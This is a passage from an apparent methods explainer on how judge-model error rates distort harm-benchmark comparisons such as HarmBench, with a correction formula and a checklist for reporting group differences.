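The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge marks as harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it marks as harmful. In an example from the same paper, two systems both have a true rate of harmful responses of 0.50, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. A TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for one system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the other, would produce these results. Equal judge accuracy therefore does not ensure that measured rates are comparable. Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges frequently marked one kind of safe response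 from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made for other models.

The formula can be turned round to estimate the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the correction gives 0.50 for both systems. The evaluator needs human labels for a sample of responses from each group to estimate the two error rates, and uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected rate.

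The same reasoning shows how much judge error it would take to produce the HarmBench gaps. Suppose that the judges catch every harmful response and that their only errors are flagging safe responses from one of the two groups being compared. To create the whole gap between closed and open-weight models, they would have to flag about 35% of the safe responses from open-weight models (0.269 / 0.776). To create the whole gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, they would have to flag only 2.6% of the safe responses from OpenAI's models (0.023 / 0.889). A modest human check could probably rule out a false-alarm rate of 35%, but ruling out one of 2.6% would take a much larger check.

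### What a benchmark report should state about groups

- **The claim.** State whether the comparison concerns these prompts, a defined population of requests, or a general trait.
- **The test of invariance.** Name the level tested, the method and the cutoff, and give the smallest violation that the test could reliably have detected. If nobody tested invariance, or the groups were too small, say so.
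- **The profile.** Give each group's results by type of request, next to any aggregate score.
- **The exceptions.** List every freed or flagged item with its content, the direction and size of the shift in points, and the likely cause. Keep the pass rates of deleted items in the report.
- **The range.** Show the group difference before any adjustment and under each reasonable set of exceptions.
- **The counting rule.** Give the number of attempts per prompt and the rule that combines them, and use the same ones for every group.
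- **The judge.** Report missed harmful responses and false alarms separately for each group.

A short statement covering the essentials for HarmBench might read: "The 48 closed models passed 77.6% of the items and the 33 open-weight models passed 50.7%. No item exceeded the strict cutoff for group differences, but the screen could detect only very large differences. We have not measured the judges' error rates separately for the two groups. These figures describe responses to HarmBench and do not establish a general difference in safety."
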